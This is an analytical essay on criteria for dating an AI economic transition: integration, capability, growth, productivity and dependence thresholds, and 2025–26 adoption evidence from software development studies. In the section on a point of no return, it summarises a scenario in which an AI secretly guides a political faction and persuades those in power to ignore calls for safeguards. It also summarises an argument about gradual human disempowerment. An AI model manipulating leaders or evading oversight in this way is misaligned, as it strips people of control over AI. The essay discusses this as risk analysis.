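If a forecaster predicts that AI will transform the economy by 2035 and growth that year is ordinary, the forecaster can say that integration was not yet complete. This will be true in 2035 and still true in 2045, because some institution will always be working around AI. The excuse resembles the ones Lakatos complained about, since it fits any outcome and so predicts nothing.

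People who emphasise integration without making its completion the threshold face a milder version of the same charge. Another comment on AI as Normal Technology, in German, asks what would refute the thesis if both slow and fast diffusion and both small and large harms count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor invite this question in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that their thesis may look "almost tautological" and that a new breakthrough should not make readers doubt it. They also describe it as partly a prescription, and no observation can refute a prescription.

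They have nevertheless taken some risk of being proved wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also expect their claims about outside barriers to come under much more strain if AI crosses capability thresholds in particular fields. According to a participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also committed to significantly changing his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. "Fairly general-purpose" is open to interpretation, but the commitment has a date and describes something people could observe.

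Defenders of completion could do the same. They might predict, for example, that among firms using the same AI models, those that finish rebuilding by 2028 will be at least twice as productive by 2030 as similar firms that are nearly finished. That prediction could be proved wrong, so the delay would no longer serve only as an excuse. Lakatos thought a young programme might need decades before it started to make successful predictions, so he would also give them time. But he was lenient towards programmes that were trying to make such predictions, and nobody appears to have made a prediction from complete integration.

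### From "it matters" to "it must be complete"

Most of these replies support the claim that integration matters, but none supports the further claim that complete integration is the threshold. Simple arithmetic shows why the second claim does not follow from the first.

Let C be the extra annual growth that AI would bring if every institution had integrated it, and let T be the extra growth that would count as transformative. In the simplest case, the effect is proportional to the share of institutions that have integrated AI. The effect then reaches T when

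integrated share = T ÷ C

Suppose T is 10 percentage points. If full integration would bring 20 points (C = 20), transformation occurs at 50% integration. If it would bring 40, transformation occurs at 25%. If it would bring only 8, even full integration would not be enough. Completion is the threshold only if C equals T. Integration matters a great deal in all these cases, since without it there is no effect. Similarly, in Nogay's formula, which multiplies autonomy by infrastructure coupling, a more autonomous AI needs less coupling to pass the threshold.

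The proportional model is crude, and a different one could support treating completion as the threshold. If all output depended on the least integrated institution, little would change until the last institution had finished integrating AI. But that is a separate claim about how the economy works, which its defenders would have to support, and the history of electricity is evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the weak claim firmly without adopting the strong one. They expect AI to have its effects through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks", and they propose no point at which these add up to a transition. Their argument against treating AGI as a milestone also applies to complete integration. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, they argue, because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion and the bomb had immediate consequences. Nobody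 would see the last office change its procedures, and most of the effects of integration would already have arrived by then.

The rejection of thresholds in *AI as Normal Technology* may have limits. *AI 2027* predicts a radical break in human history, yet in November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreeing that AI will be a normal technology "before strong AGI". They still disagree about what comes later. But the boundary they agreed on is a level of capability, not the number of institutions that have adopted the technology.

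### AGI is badly defined too

A defender of complete integration might reply that AGI is no clearer, which is largely true. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a compilation of more than 20 definitions of AGI and related concepts. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw marginal improvements at best. AI companies also have strong financial reasons to announce that they have built AGI.

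However, flaws in a rival criterion do not make "complete integration" a sound one. The comparison shows that both criteria need revision, but revision improves one more than the other.

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks it is time to drop the term "AGI". She advises anyone predicting a phase change to name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. That explanation may be wrong, but it identifies a mechanism. Anthropic has already tried to turn a similar idea into a quantitative rule.

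Toner's advice is more damaging when applied to complete integration. Someone who asks what converting the last institution would trigger will probably settle on something more specific, such as a licensing office that delays everyone else or a format that most hospitals have adopted. Each of these could be a sensible milestone, but a forecaster who has named one no longer needs the word "complete".

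### Lower levels, or no threshold

A forecaster can keep integration as the criterion by choosing a lower level and giving a reason for it. In the earlier example of 50 record systems, connecting 45 of them covers 81% of the possible pairs. Insurers might then stop accepting paper claims, which would force the remaining hospitals to convert or lose their income. The insurers' response would be the reason for choosing that level. A forecaster could also find a level by dividing T by C, but the result can be no better than the estimate of C, about which economists disagree widely.

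The alternative is to measure integration without setting a threshold. Historians can compare how fast literacy rose in different countries, and check whether economic growth followed, without deciding at what percentage a country becomes literate. Similar data on AI integration would let researchers find out whether its effects jump at some level, whereas a 100% criterion assumes in advance where the jump occurs.

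Good measurements would have to record how people use AI, since access alone means little. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors said they used AI, counting those who had it transcribe their dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Medicine seems far along in adopting AI by the overall figure but barely started by the one for second opinions, and neither figure shows whether any hospital had changed who reads the scans.

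## Criteria based on outcomes or on dependence

Many researchers date the AI transition by its results, regardless of how capable the systems are or how many offices use them. A historian studying whether electricity had transformed American industry would probably do the same, looking at what factories produced before counting their motors. Other researchers date the transition from the point when it can't be reversed, because institutions can no longer work without AI or no longer need people.

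### As large as the industrial revolution

Most outcome definitions go back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which Holden Karnofsky set out Open Philanthropy's rough definition of transformative AI by comparing it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He chose these revolutions because he believed they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the definition refers to an extremely large change and may differ from what people usually mean by a "transformative technology".

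Karnofsky admitted that the rough definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI would meet it by being able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also meet it by being able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third way is for AI-based surveillance or weapons to drive the transition. The test based on jobs and wages is a capability threshold, because AI could pass it before anyone had lost a job. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but neither strictly implies the other.

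Economists including Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek have organised a statement that AI could drive an economic transformation larger and much faster than the industrial revolution (Forbes, 2026).

The comparison with the industrial revolution conveys the size of the change but is a poor guide to its date. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) places the industrial revolution in Britain between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, and finds no consensus that any single technology caused it. A forecaster who predicts "another industrial revolution by 2040" could mean that it will have started or finished by then.

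### Putting a number on the change

The 2019 survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* sets the threshold at AI replacing people for half of economically useful work, but acknowledges that researchers had not agreed on any particular level. Although this definition concerns replacing people, the survey asked what share of paid tasks AI could feasibly do as well as a typical person. The median answers in 2018 were 21.5% at the time and 60% within ten years. AI could therefore become able to do half of paid tasks while nearly everyone still had the same job.

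A criterion based on a share of work must also specify the date of the tasks it counts. In a 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal observe that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800.

Other definitions use total output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the previous peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it returned to 100 a year later, output would have grown 43%, but it would have to pass 130 to meet this definition.

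They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their argument starts from the fact that an economy cannot easily buy more people, but it could buy more AI workers and use what they produce to buy still more. In their simplest model, technology never improves and equipment hardly wears out. Output still grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

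where c is the cost of an AI that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy invests. From the price of computer chips and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. If equipment wore out at about 30% a year, it would have to invest about 40%. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, and Erdil and Besiroglu regard regulation as one of the more serious obstacles.

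*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses productivity instead. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper requires AI to raise total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3–5% a year.

The same events can meet one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose AI takes over half of all work at no cost, and everyone moves to the other half, where each task takes as long as before. Output doubles. If this takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5% a year to growth, which would probably satisfy the productivity definition but is far below explosive growth. If it takes two years, it adds about 41% a year and satisfies both.

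An economy could also have explosive growth without meeting the productivity definition. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, output grows only because AI workers and machines multiply. If statisticians counted each AI worker as an input, total factor productivity would not rise.

The productivity threshold is also low enough that American manufacturing passed it during the surge of the 1920s, which few people would consider as transformative as the invention of farming.

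Official statistics may miss part of the change. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz, who find that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If an AI doctor gave everyone excellent free advice, health could improve greatly while measured output fell, because people would pay for fewer appointments.

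### Growth modes and tests for a singularity

The thresholds of 50% and 130% are round numbers, whereas the economist Robin Hanson derives a criterion from economic history. He divides the human past into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. Under hunting and gathering, the population the world could support doubled about every 225,000 years, and under farming the economy doubled about every 900 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time over the last century at about 15 years. He thinks industry is still speeding up, towards a doubling time of about six years.

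Each new mode was therefore 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. A similar jump from a doubling time of six years would give an economy that doubles every week or two. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts from this that within a century or so the economy will switch, in under five years, to doubling at least once a month. Monthly doubling would increase output about 4,000-fold in a year, so an economy growing by a steady 30% a year would fall far short of a new mode in Hanson's sense.

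His criterion does not depend on anyone's view of AI, and nearly everyone would notice if the economy met it. But it extrapolates from only two transitions, and the early figures are little more than guesses. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a statistical model of long-run growth conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may be no more enlightening than verbal argument.

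The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defines the singularity as a boundary after which advances in computing make growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens in his model depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, including labour. If the replacement is easy enough, capital (machines, buildings and software) earns a growing share of income, and growth accelerates even when innovation continues at the same pace.

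The model makes predictions that economists can check. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%, but productivity growth was slowing down. Futurism adds that the prices of capital goods should be falling faster. Summaries differ on the number of tests. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* says that the data contradicted four of six predictions, while Futurism says that the economy met two of seven conditions. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, but economists can repeat the tests every year.

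Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, make substitution the definition itself. They call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In the extreme case of perfect substitution,

output = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces. Labour's share of income is then BL ÷ (AK + BL), which falls towards zero as machines build more machines.

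Suppose workers produce a steady 100 units a year and machines produce 50, and the machines' output grows by 30% a year. Total output grows by only 10% in the first year, because machines account for only a third of it at the start. After ten years, machines produce about 689 units and labour's share has fallen from two-thirds to about an eighth, but the economy is growing by 26% a year, still below 30%. An economist watching labour's share would see the change long before one waiting for explosive growth. But labour's share is not an infallible sign, since Trammell and Korinek also describe a special case in which growth accelerates while labour's share stays constant.

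### The decisive moment may come before the growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, raised a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point might come years before world output accelerates.

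Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and might follow after different delays once AI gains them. Anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the loss of control could come before faster economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single AI that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running even if it cost a million dollars a day. It might not have to seize power if it could persuade those in charge to keep ignoring the people who wanted more safeguards. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, and it would then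 do little for growth.

In Davidson's terms, this would be an impact takeoff that did not show up in the growth figures. Kokotajlo offers a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output was apparently still on its ancient trend, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay disputed the parallel, pointing out that population growth had already accelerated by 1700, which suggests that the old trend was breaking. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought that most of his argument still held. He also accepted that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He claims only that output is an unreliable guide,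 which requires just a few plausible cases in which faster growth and the point of no return come at different times.

One way to repair an output criterion is to remove the wait for adoption. Kokotajlo quotes a definition from Ajeya Cotra, who counted software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition sets a capability threshold but expresses it as a growth rate. No actual growth figure could show that AI had reached the threshold, because the definition describes an economy that does not yet exist.

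### Practically irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also care about points of no return, though not only catastrophic ones. They think every transformative change is practically irreversible. They call a change irreversible if its effects last, if undoing it is impossible or would take enormous resources, and if it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. It is *practically* irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time.

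They then separate three levels according to how broad and how extreme the change is.

| Level | What AI could change irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One field, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, with radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

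Irreversibility alone would be a weak test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have kept for about 140 years although many people think other layouts are better. That change is locked in but would not count as transformative, which is why breadth and extremity also matter. The levels also concern AI with the *potential* for such changes, so a system could qualify before it had changed anything.

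Nuclear weapons and electricity are irreversible for different reasons. Governments cannot forget how to build nuclear weapons, and each has to plan for the possibility that others will build them. Electricity is irreversible because people rely on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, since healthcare and trade would break down. Only electricity meets a dependence criterion, because institutions such as hospitals can operate without nuclear weapons. AI could become irreversible for either reason. Autonomous weapons might be like nuclear weapons in this respect, while a tax office that could no longer process returns by hand would rely on AI as people rely on electricity.

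*Making intelligence public* (Ibrahimov, 2025) applies the idea to whole societies. Oktay Ibrahimov, a researcher in Baku, places the threshold at the point where AI becomes indispensable to everyday economic, administrative and civic routines. One sign is that organisations no longer maintain their manual fallbacks. He expects a country to reach this point when government policy, public demand and the necessary skills and infrastructure all support it. The framework is still largely untested. His main case, Azerbaijan, had not crossed the threshold, so it provides no example of a crossing.

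### Institutions that no longer need people

Ibrahimov assumes that people will keep governing the systems they depend on. Jan Kulveit and co-authors question this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI tried to seize power.

Governments, firms and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, emigrating, refusing to fight or shopping elsewhere. If competition leads each institution to replace people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better, every replacement may look sensible by itself, but each removes a reason for the institution to respond to people. These losses can reinforce one another. Firms that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence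 governments, and a government that no longer relied on workers' taxes would have less reason to resist. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence.

Economic theory supports part of this argument. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. They add that governments could not then keep relying on wage taxes. The growing number of machines that Trammell and Korinek describe would have the same effect on the tax base.

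But people can be unnecessary and still have power. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments compete for their votes. Citizens might also own shares in the AI companies, or use AI to watch officials more closely. The reply is that retired people rely on courts, police forces and civil services staffed by other people, whose cooperation a government would need to ignore an election. Their example therefore can't show whether voting rights would keep their force if AI did those jobs too, which seems to be the most important open question about the argument.

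Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to need people less, is a different criterion from dependence on AI. A hospital could be unable to work without AI and still need its doctors as much as before. A fully automated trading firm might need no people but still be able to switch to a different kind of software. A forecaster who talks about "dependence" therefore has to specify whether it means that institutions need AI or that they need people less.

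### A test from evolutionary biology

Biologists have a test for when separate organisms have become one, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They noticed that in many of the largest changes in the history of life, units that could reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria, but they have since lost most of their genes or passed them to the host cell and can no longer live outside it.

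Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology has applied this thinking to humans and AI in a 2023 paper and in a 2025 paper with Michael Hochberg. Both papers discuss whether people and AI could become a new evolutionary individual, a combination on which natural selection acts as a unit. They present this as a possibility, not as something that has already happened.

Unlike "complete integration", the biological test has a rationale unrelated to forecasts about AI. Losing independence changes how bacteria and their host evolve. As long as the bacteria can leave and reproduce alone, selection can favour those that exploit the host. Once they cannot leave, their success depends on the host's, and selection starts to act on the two as a unit.

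People do not meet this test today, because they can have children and raise them without AI. AI systems come closer, since they cannot yet build and maintain their own chips and power stations without human help. But dependence on one side does not create a new individual. Maize can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, yet farmers can grow other crops, so people and maize remain separate organisms. To meet the test, humans would have to depend on something like a food supply or medical system that could not keep children alive without AI. Even then, selection would have to act on the combination, which could take many human generations, and society might change radically long before that.

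### The last institution that can work without AI

Dependence is the closest well-motivated criterion to complete integration. Both concern institutions rather than models, and both describe a state in which people no longer work around AI. Dependence also gives a reason to care about the last institution to adopt AI. While one hospital still reads its scans without AI, others can copy its methods and hire its staff if their own systems fail. Once that hospital adopts AI too, the knowledge starts to disappear. The last adoption could therefore matter much more than one in the middle, which the simple argument that benefits accumulate could not explain.

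Even so, it doesn't follow that completion is the right threshold. A school that trained radiologists to work without AI could preserve the knowledge after every hospital had switched to AI. Without such a school, hospitals could still fall back on manual work until the last trained staff had retired or forgotten their skills, perhaps decades after integration was complete.

Dependence can also arrive well before complete integration. Suppose a hospital's radiologists can read 120 scans a day, and AI has allowed it to accept 200. AI reads only 80 of them, or 40%, but if it fails, 80 patients a day go without a result. A second hospital passes all 200 scans through AI but employs enough radiologists to read every one by hand. That hospital has completed its integration and can still do without AI. What makes the first hospital dependent is the gap between the work it has taken on and the work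 its people could do alone:

shortfall = work required − capacity without AI

That capacity is hard to measure. The second hospital may have 20 qualified radiologists, but if they have spent five years approving the AI's findings, nobody knows how many scans they could read unaided. A drill would provide some evidence, but getting through one afternoon does not show that the staff could manage for a month, when they would be tired and the backlog would be growing. The only conclusive test is to switch the AI off for a long time. That test becomes more dangerous the more a hospital depends on the AI, and no responsible government would risk patients' lives to run it.

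Estimates made without such a test could be wrong in either direction. People improvise in emergencies, so a hospital might cope better than its managers expected by postponing routine scans and calling in retired doctors. It might cope worse if its emergency plan relied on the failed AI system, which kept the list of retired doctors and their telephone numbers.

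## Does economic change wait for integration? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Economists can test whether AI's effects require integration by looking at when those effects arrive. They don't have to switch anything off, so they avoid the possible danger of testing whether a hospital depends on AI. If capability is enough, output should rise soon after developers release a better model, and for nearly everyone who uses it. If organisations have to rebuild first, output should rise only after they do. Firms with the same model would then gain very different amounts, and a firm that had changed nothing would gain little from the next release.

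Slow growth so far cannot show whether economic change waits for integration, because weak AI and unprepared organisations would both cause it. If an insurer tries an AI claims assessor and goes back to its human assessors a month later, the AI could have been too weak or the insurer could have been unprepared.

### Broad use and shallow use

Individual Americans have taken up AI very quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) compares ChatGPT with older technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Newer technologies have tended to spread faster, and on that trend ChatGPT would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans. Instead, 10% were using it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

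By May 2026, 62% of Americans said they used generative AI at work or at home, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Nearly 90% of these users used it every week, but only about a quarter, or roughly 15% of Americans, used it every day. Two surveys of use at work show it still rising towards 50%, while a third shows a fall.

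Firms are well behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a supplement on AI that the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey between November 2025 and January 2026, and finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32% of workers, since large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it. Firms expected the overall share of firms using AI to reach 22% within six months.

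Most of this use was narrow. Of the firms using AI, 57% had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. The remaining 43% make up only about 8% of all firms:

18% × 43% ≈ 8%

Workers were using AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, more than the share of firms that had adopted it. They mainly used it to write, analyse documents and search for information. Some employees had evidently started without waiting for their employer to adopt AI, and some firms had adopted AI that their staff did not use directly.

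Other surveys give much higher figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI use at 88% of surveyed organisations. The Census sample represents all American firms, most of which are small, so the two numbers describe different populations. They agree better on depth of use, because very few of the organisations in the 88% had deployed AI agents, with the share in single digits for nearly every business function. Figures for individuals also depend heavily on what the survey counts. The AI Index puts US adoption at 28.3%, less than half the Digital Economy Lab's 62%.

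Bonney and colleagues also report that firms which integrate AI more broadly perform better, as the integration side would predict, though well-run firms may simply have more money and time to experiment. Their finding on jobs is more informative. Employment fell at firms that deployed AI in business functions and invested in their operations, but once the analysis accounted for those choices, workers' own use of AI was not associated with falling employment. The effect on employment seems to come much more from what the firm does with AI than from what its employees do with a chatbot. Even so, only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs.

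None of this shows why use is narrow. A firm may use AI only in its marketing department because it has not reorganised the others, or because AI writes decent advertisements but handles accounts badly. Executives do not seem to expect adoption to grow quickly. In a survey of seven countries between May and July 2026, covered by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the share of firms using any AI was expected to rise by only 4% on net over three years. Counting adopters also has limits, and the lab calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a broader economic impact.

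### Programmers write far more and release a little more

Programming is the best place to look for an effect, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of nearly everything they do. They save their work in batches called commits. When a change is ready, they submit it to colleagues as a pull request, and it becomes part of the product if the colleagues approve it. Periodically they publish a new version, called a release.

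In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made an unreliable comparison because many were probably using AI privately. The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted the autocomplete tools of 2022 and the 2025 agents that write code alongside the developer.

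| What they counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

When agents that work unattended are added, the three generations of tools together raise commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would exaggerate these effects. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, far less than the agents did.

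They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage below with human work. Two numbers describe it. The output from below has a weight of 0.75, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity that low means that more code is of little use without more human attention. If the stage below grows by a factor g and people work no more than before, the next stage grows by a factor of

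(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files, compared with an actual increase of 51%. Repeating the calculation up to the last stage gives 9% more releases, compared with an actual 10%. The match is expected, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two numbers to fit autocomplete. Under the formula, even if better tools wrote unlimited code, g⁻³ would only fall to zero, so files could rise by at most 59% and releases by less than 10%.

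Interactive agents doubled that limit, raising releases by 20%, because they also help with the later stages, while autocomplete only helps with typing. This matters for the choice between capability and integration because the later stages looked like a human bottleneck in 2022, and better tools removed part of it. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow further as AI takes over more of the chain.

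The timing of the gains also points to model capability as the cause. Among developers who adopted the agent Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits first declined and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, saw no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the growing gains. However, nobody has shown that software releases rose as commits did.

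### Apps that nobody opens

Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But each month's new apps attracted no more ratings in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% over 2025. Google's and Chrome's stores also had more new products but no more total use.

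Demirer and colleagues conclude that this rules out most ways the extra apps could have benefited consumers. That may go too far. If the number of apps doubles while the share that finds a small audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with a small audience still rises by a third. Some of those apps might suit their few users much better than a popular app did.

Neither side easily explains why the new apps have not attracted more users. The apps may be poor, either because the AI is not capable enough or because people put too little effort into polishing them. But people also have limited time for apps, and they may never notice even a perfect one. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart. If demand is the limit, neither a better model nor a reorganised software company will raise total use by much.

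App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may hold most of the value. Limited AI capability may again be the problem there. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a benchmark, SaaSBench, on which AI still had difficulty configuring and connecting the many parts of a business system. It also describes a physicist who was supervising an AI coding agent and noticed a physically invalid calculation that had passed every numerical test. If AI is weak at connecting systems, firms cannot yet rely on it to handle its own integration, and a delay that looks organisational would end when the models improved.

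### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

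The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut the work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise.

The finding by He and colleagues is compatible with Demirer and colleagues' results, although the two are sometimes contrasted. Pull requests are in the middle of the chain, and Demirer and colleagues also found large gains at that stage, 65% for interactive agents in general and 145% for Claude Code. He and colleagues did not measure releases, customers or revenue. They add that a company can push through far more code without an obvious fall in quality, although undone changes are a crude measure that misses many defects.

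The speed-up was slow and uneven, as the integration side would expect. Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew with continued use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The estimated gain from AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

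The company also had to change how it checked code. Pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company then let AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84%. Without this change, the new code would have piled up like claims waiting for the manager's signature. The change required both a decision by the company and an AI that could review code well enough for the company to risk it.

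The two studies do seem to conflict on one point. He and colleagues found that developers using AI gained no more than non-users after any of three major model releases, including Opus 4.5. Their method explains much of this. To isolate the effect of each developer's own AI use, they removed every change that reached the whole company in the same month, including any from a better model that everyone starts using at once. By the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

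Demirer and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. All the developers in their Claude Code group started within the same three weeks, so they all had about six months of practice when the better model arrived. A sharp rise just after a release looks much more like an effect of the model than of practice, but both could have contributed. Autocomplete is an imperfect comparison because developers have less to learn about accepting or rejecting a suggestion than about directing an agent.

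The company's total increase in output is consistent with either view. Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, and He and colleagues can attribute a factor of about 1.5 to individual developers' AI use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It might reflect better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI, and the records don't show which.

### Freelance projects

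The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do the work, separately from whether an organisation can adopt them. It gives agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis, that a professional has already completed for pay. Human judges then decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The agent has no colleagues to persuade and no old records system to connect to, so the client's slow habits cannot explain a failure.

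When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In late 2025, AI could not do 97 or 98 of every 100 such projects to a professional standard, which is enough to explain its small effect on this kind of work without blaming slow institutions. AI's limited ability is a weaker explanation at 41%, and it will be weaker still if the score keeps rising. Part of the rise came from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. Scaffolding is a kind of technical integration, but AI companies can build it once for everybody.

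Patel's argument that employers would quickly hire AI workers if the AI were good enough therefore looks reasonable for 2025. It has not yet been fairly tested at late-2026 levels of AI capability.

### Epoch's own office

Tests with clear questions and answers had already suggested that AI was ready for much more. GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to build, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI says it thinks the benchmark was at fault because it left out much of what makes the real job hard, though someone who believes in integration could present the same gap as proof that firms were wasting a capable technology.

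Epoch's staff then tested this on their own work. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. By October, colleagues had given six models 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the context they needed, use tools and meet the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

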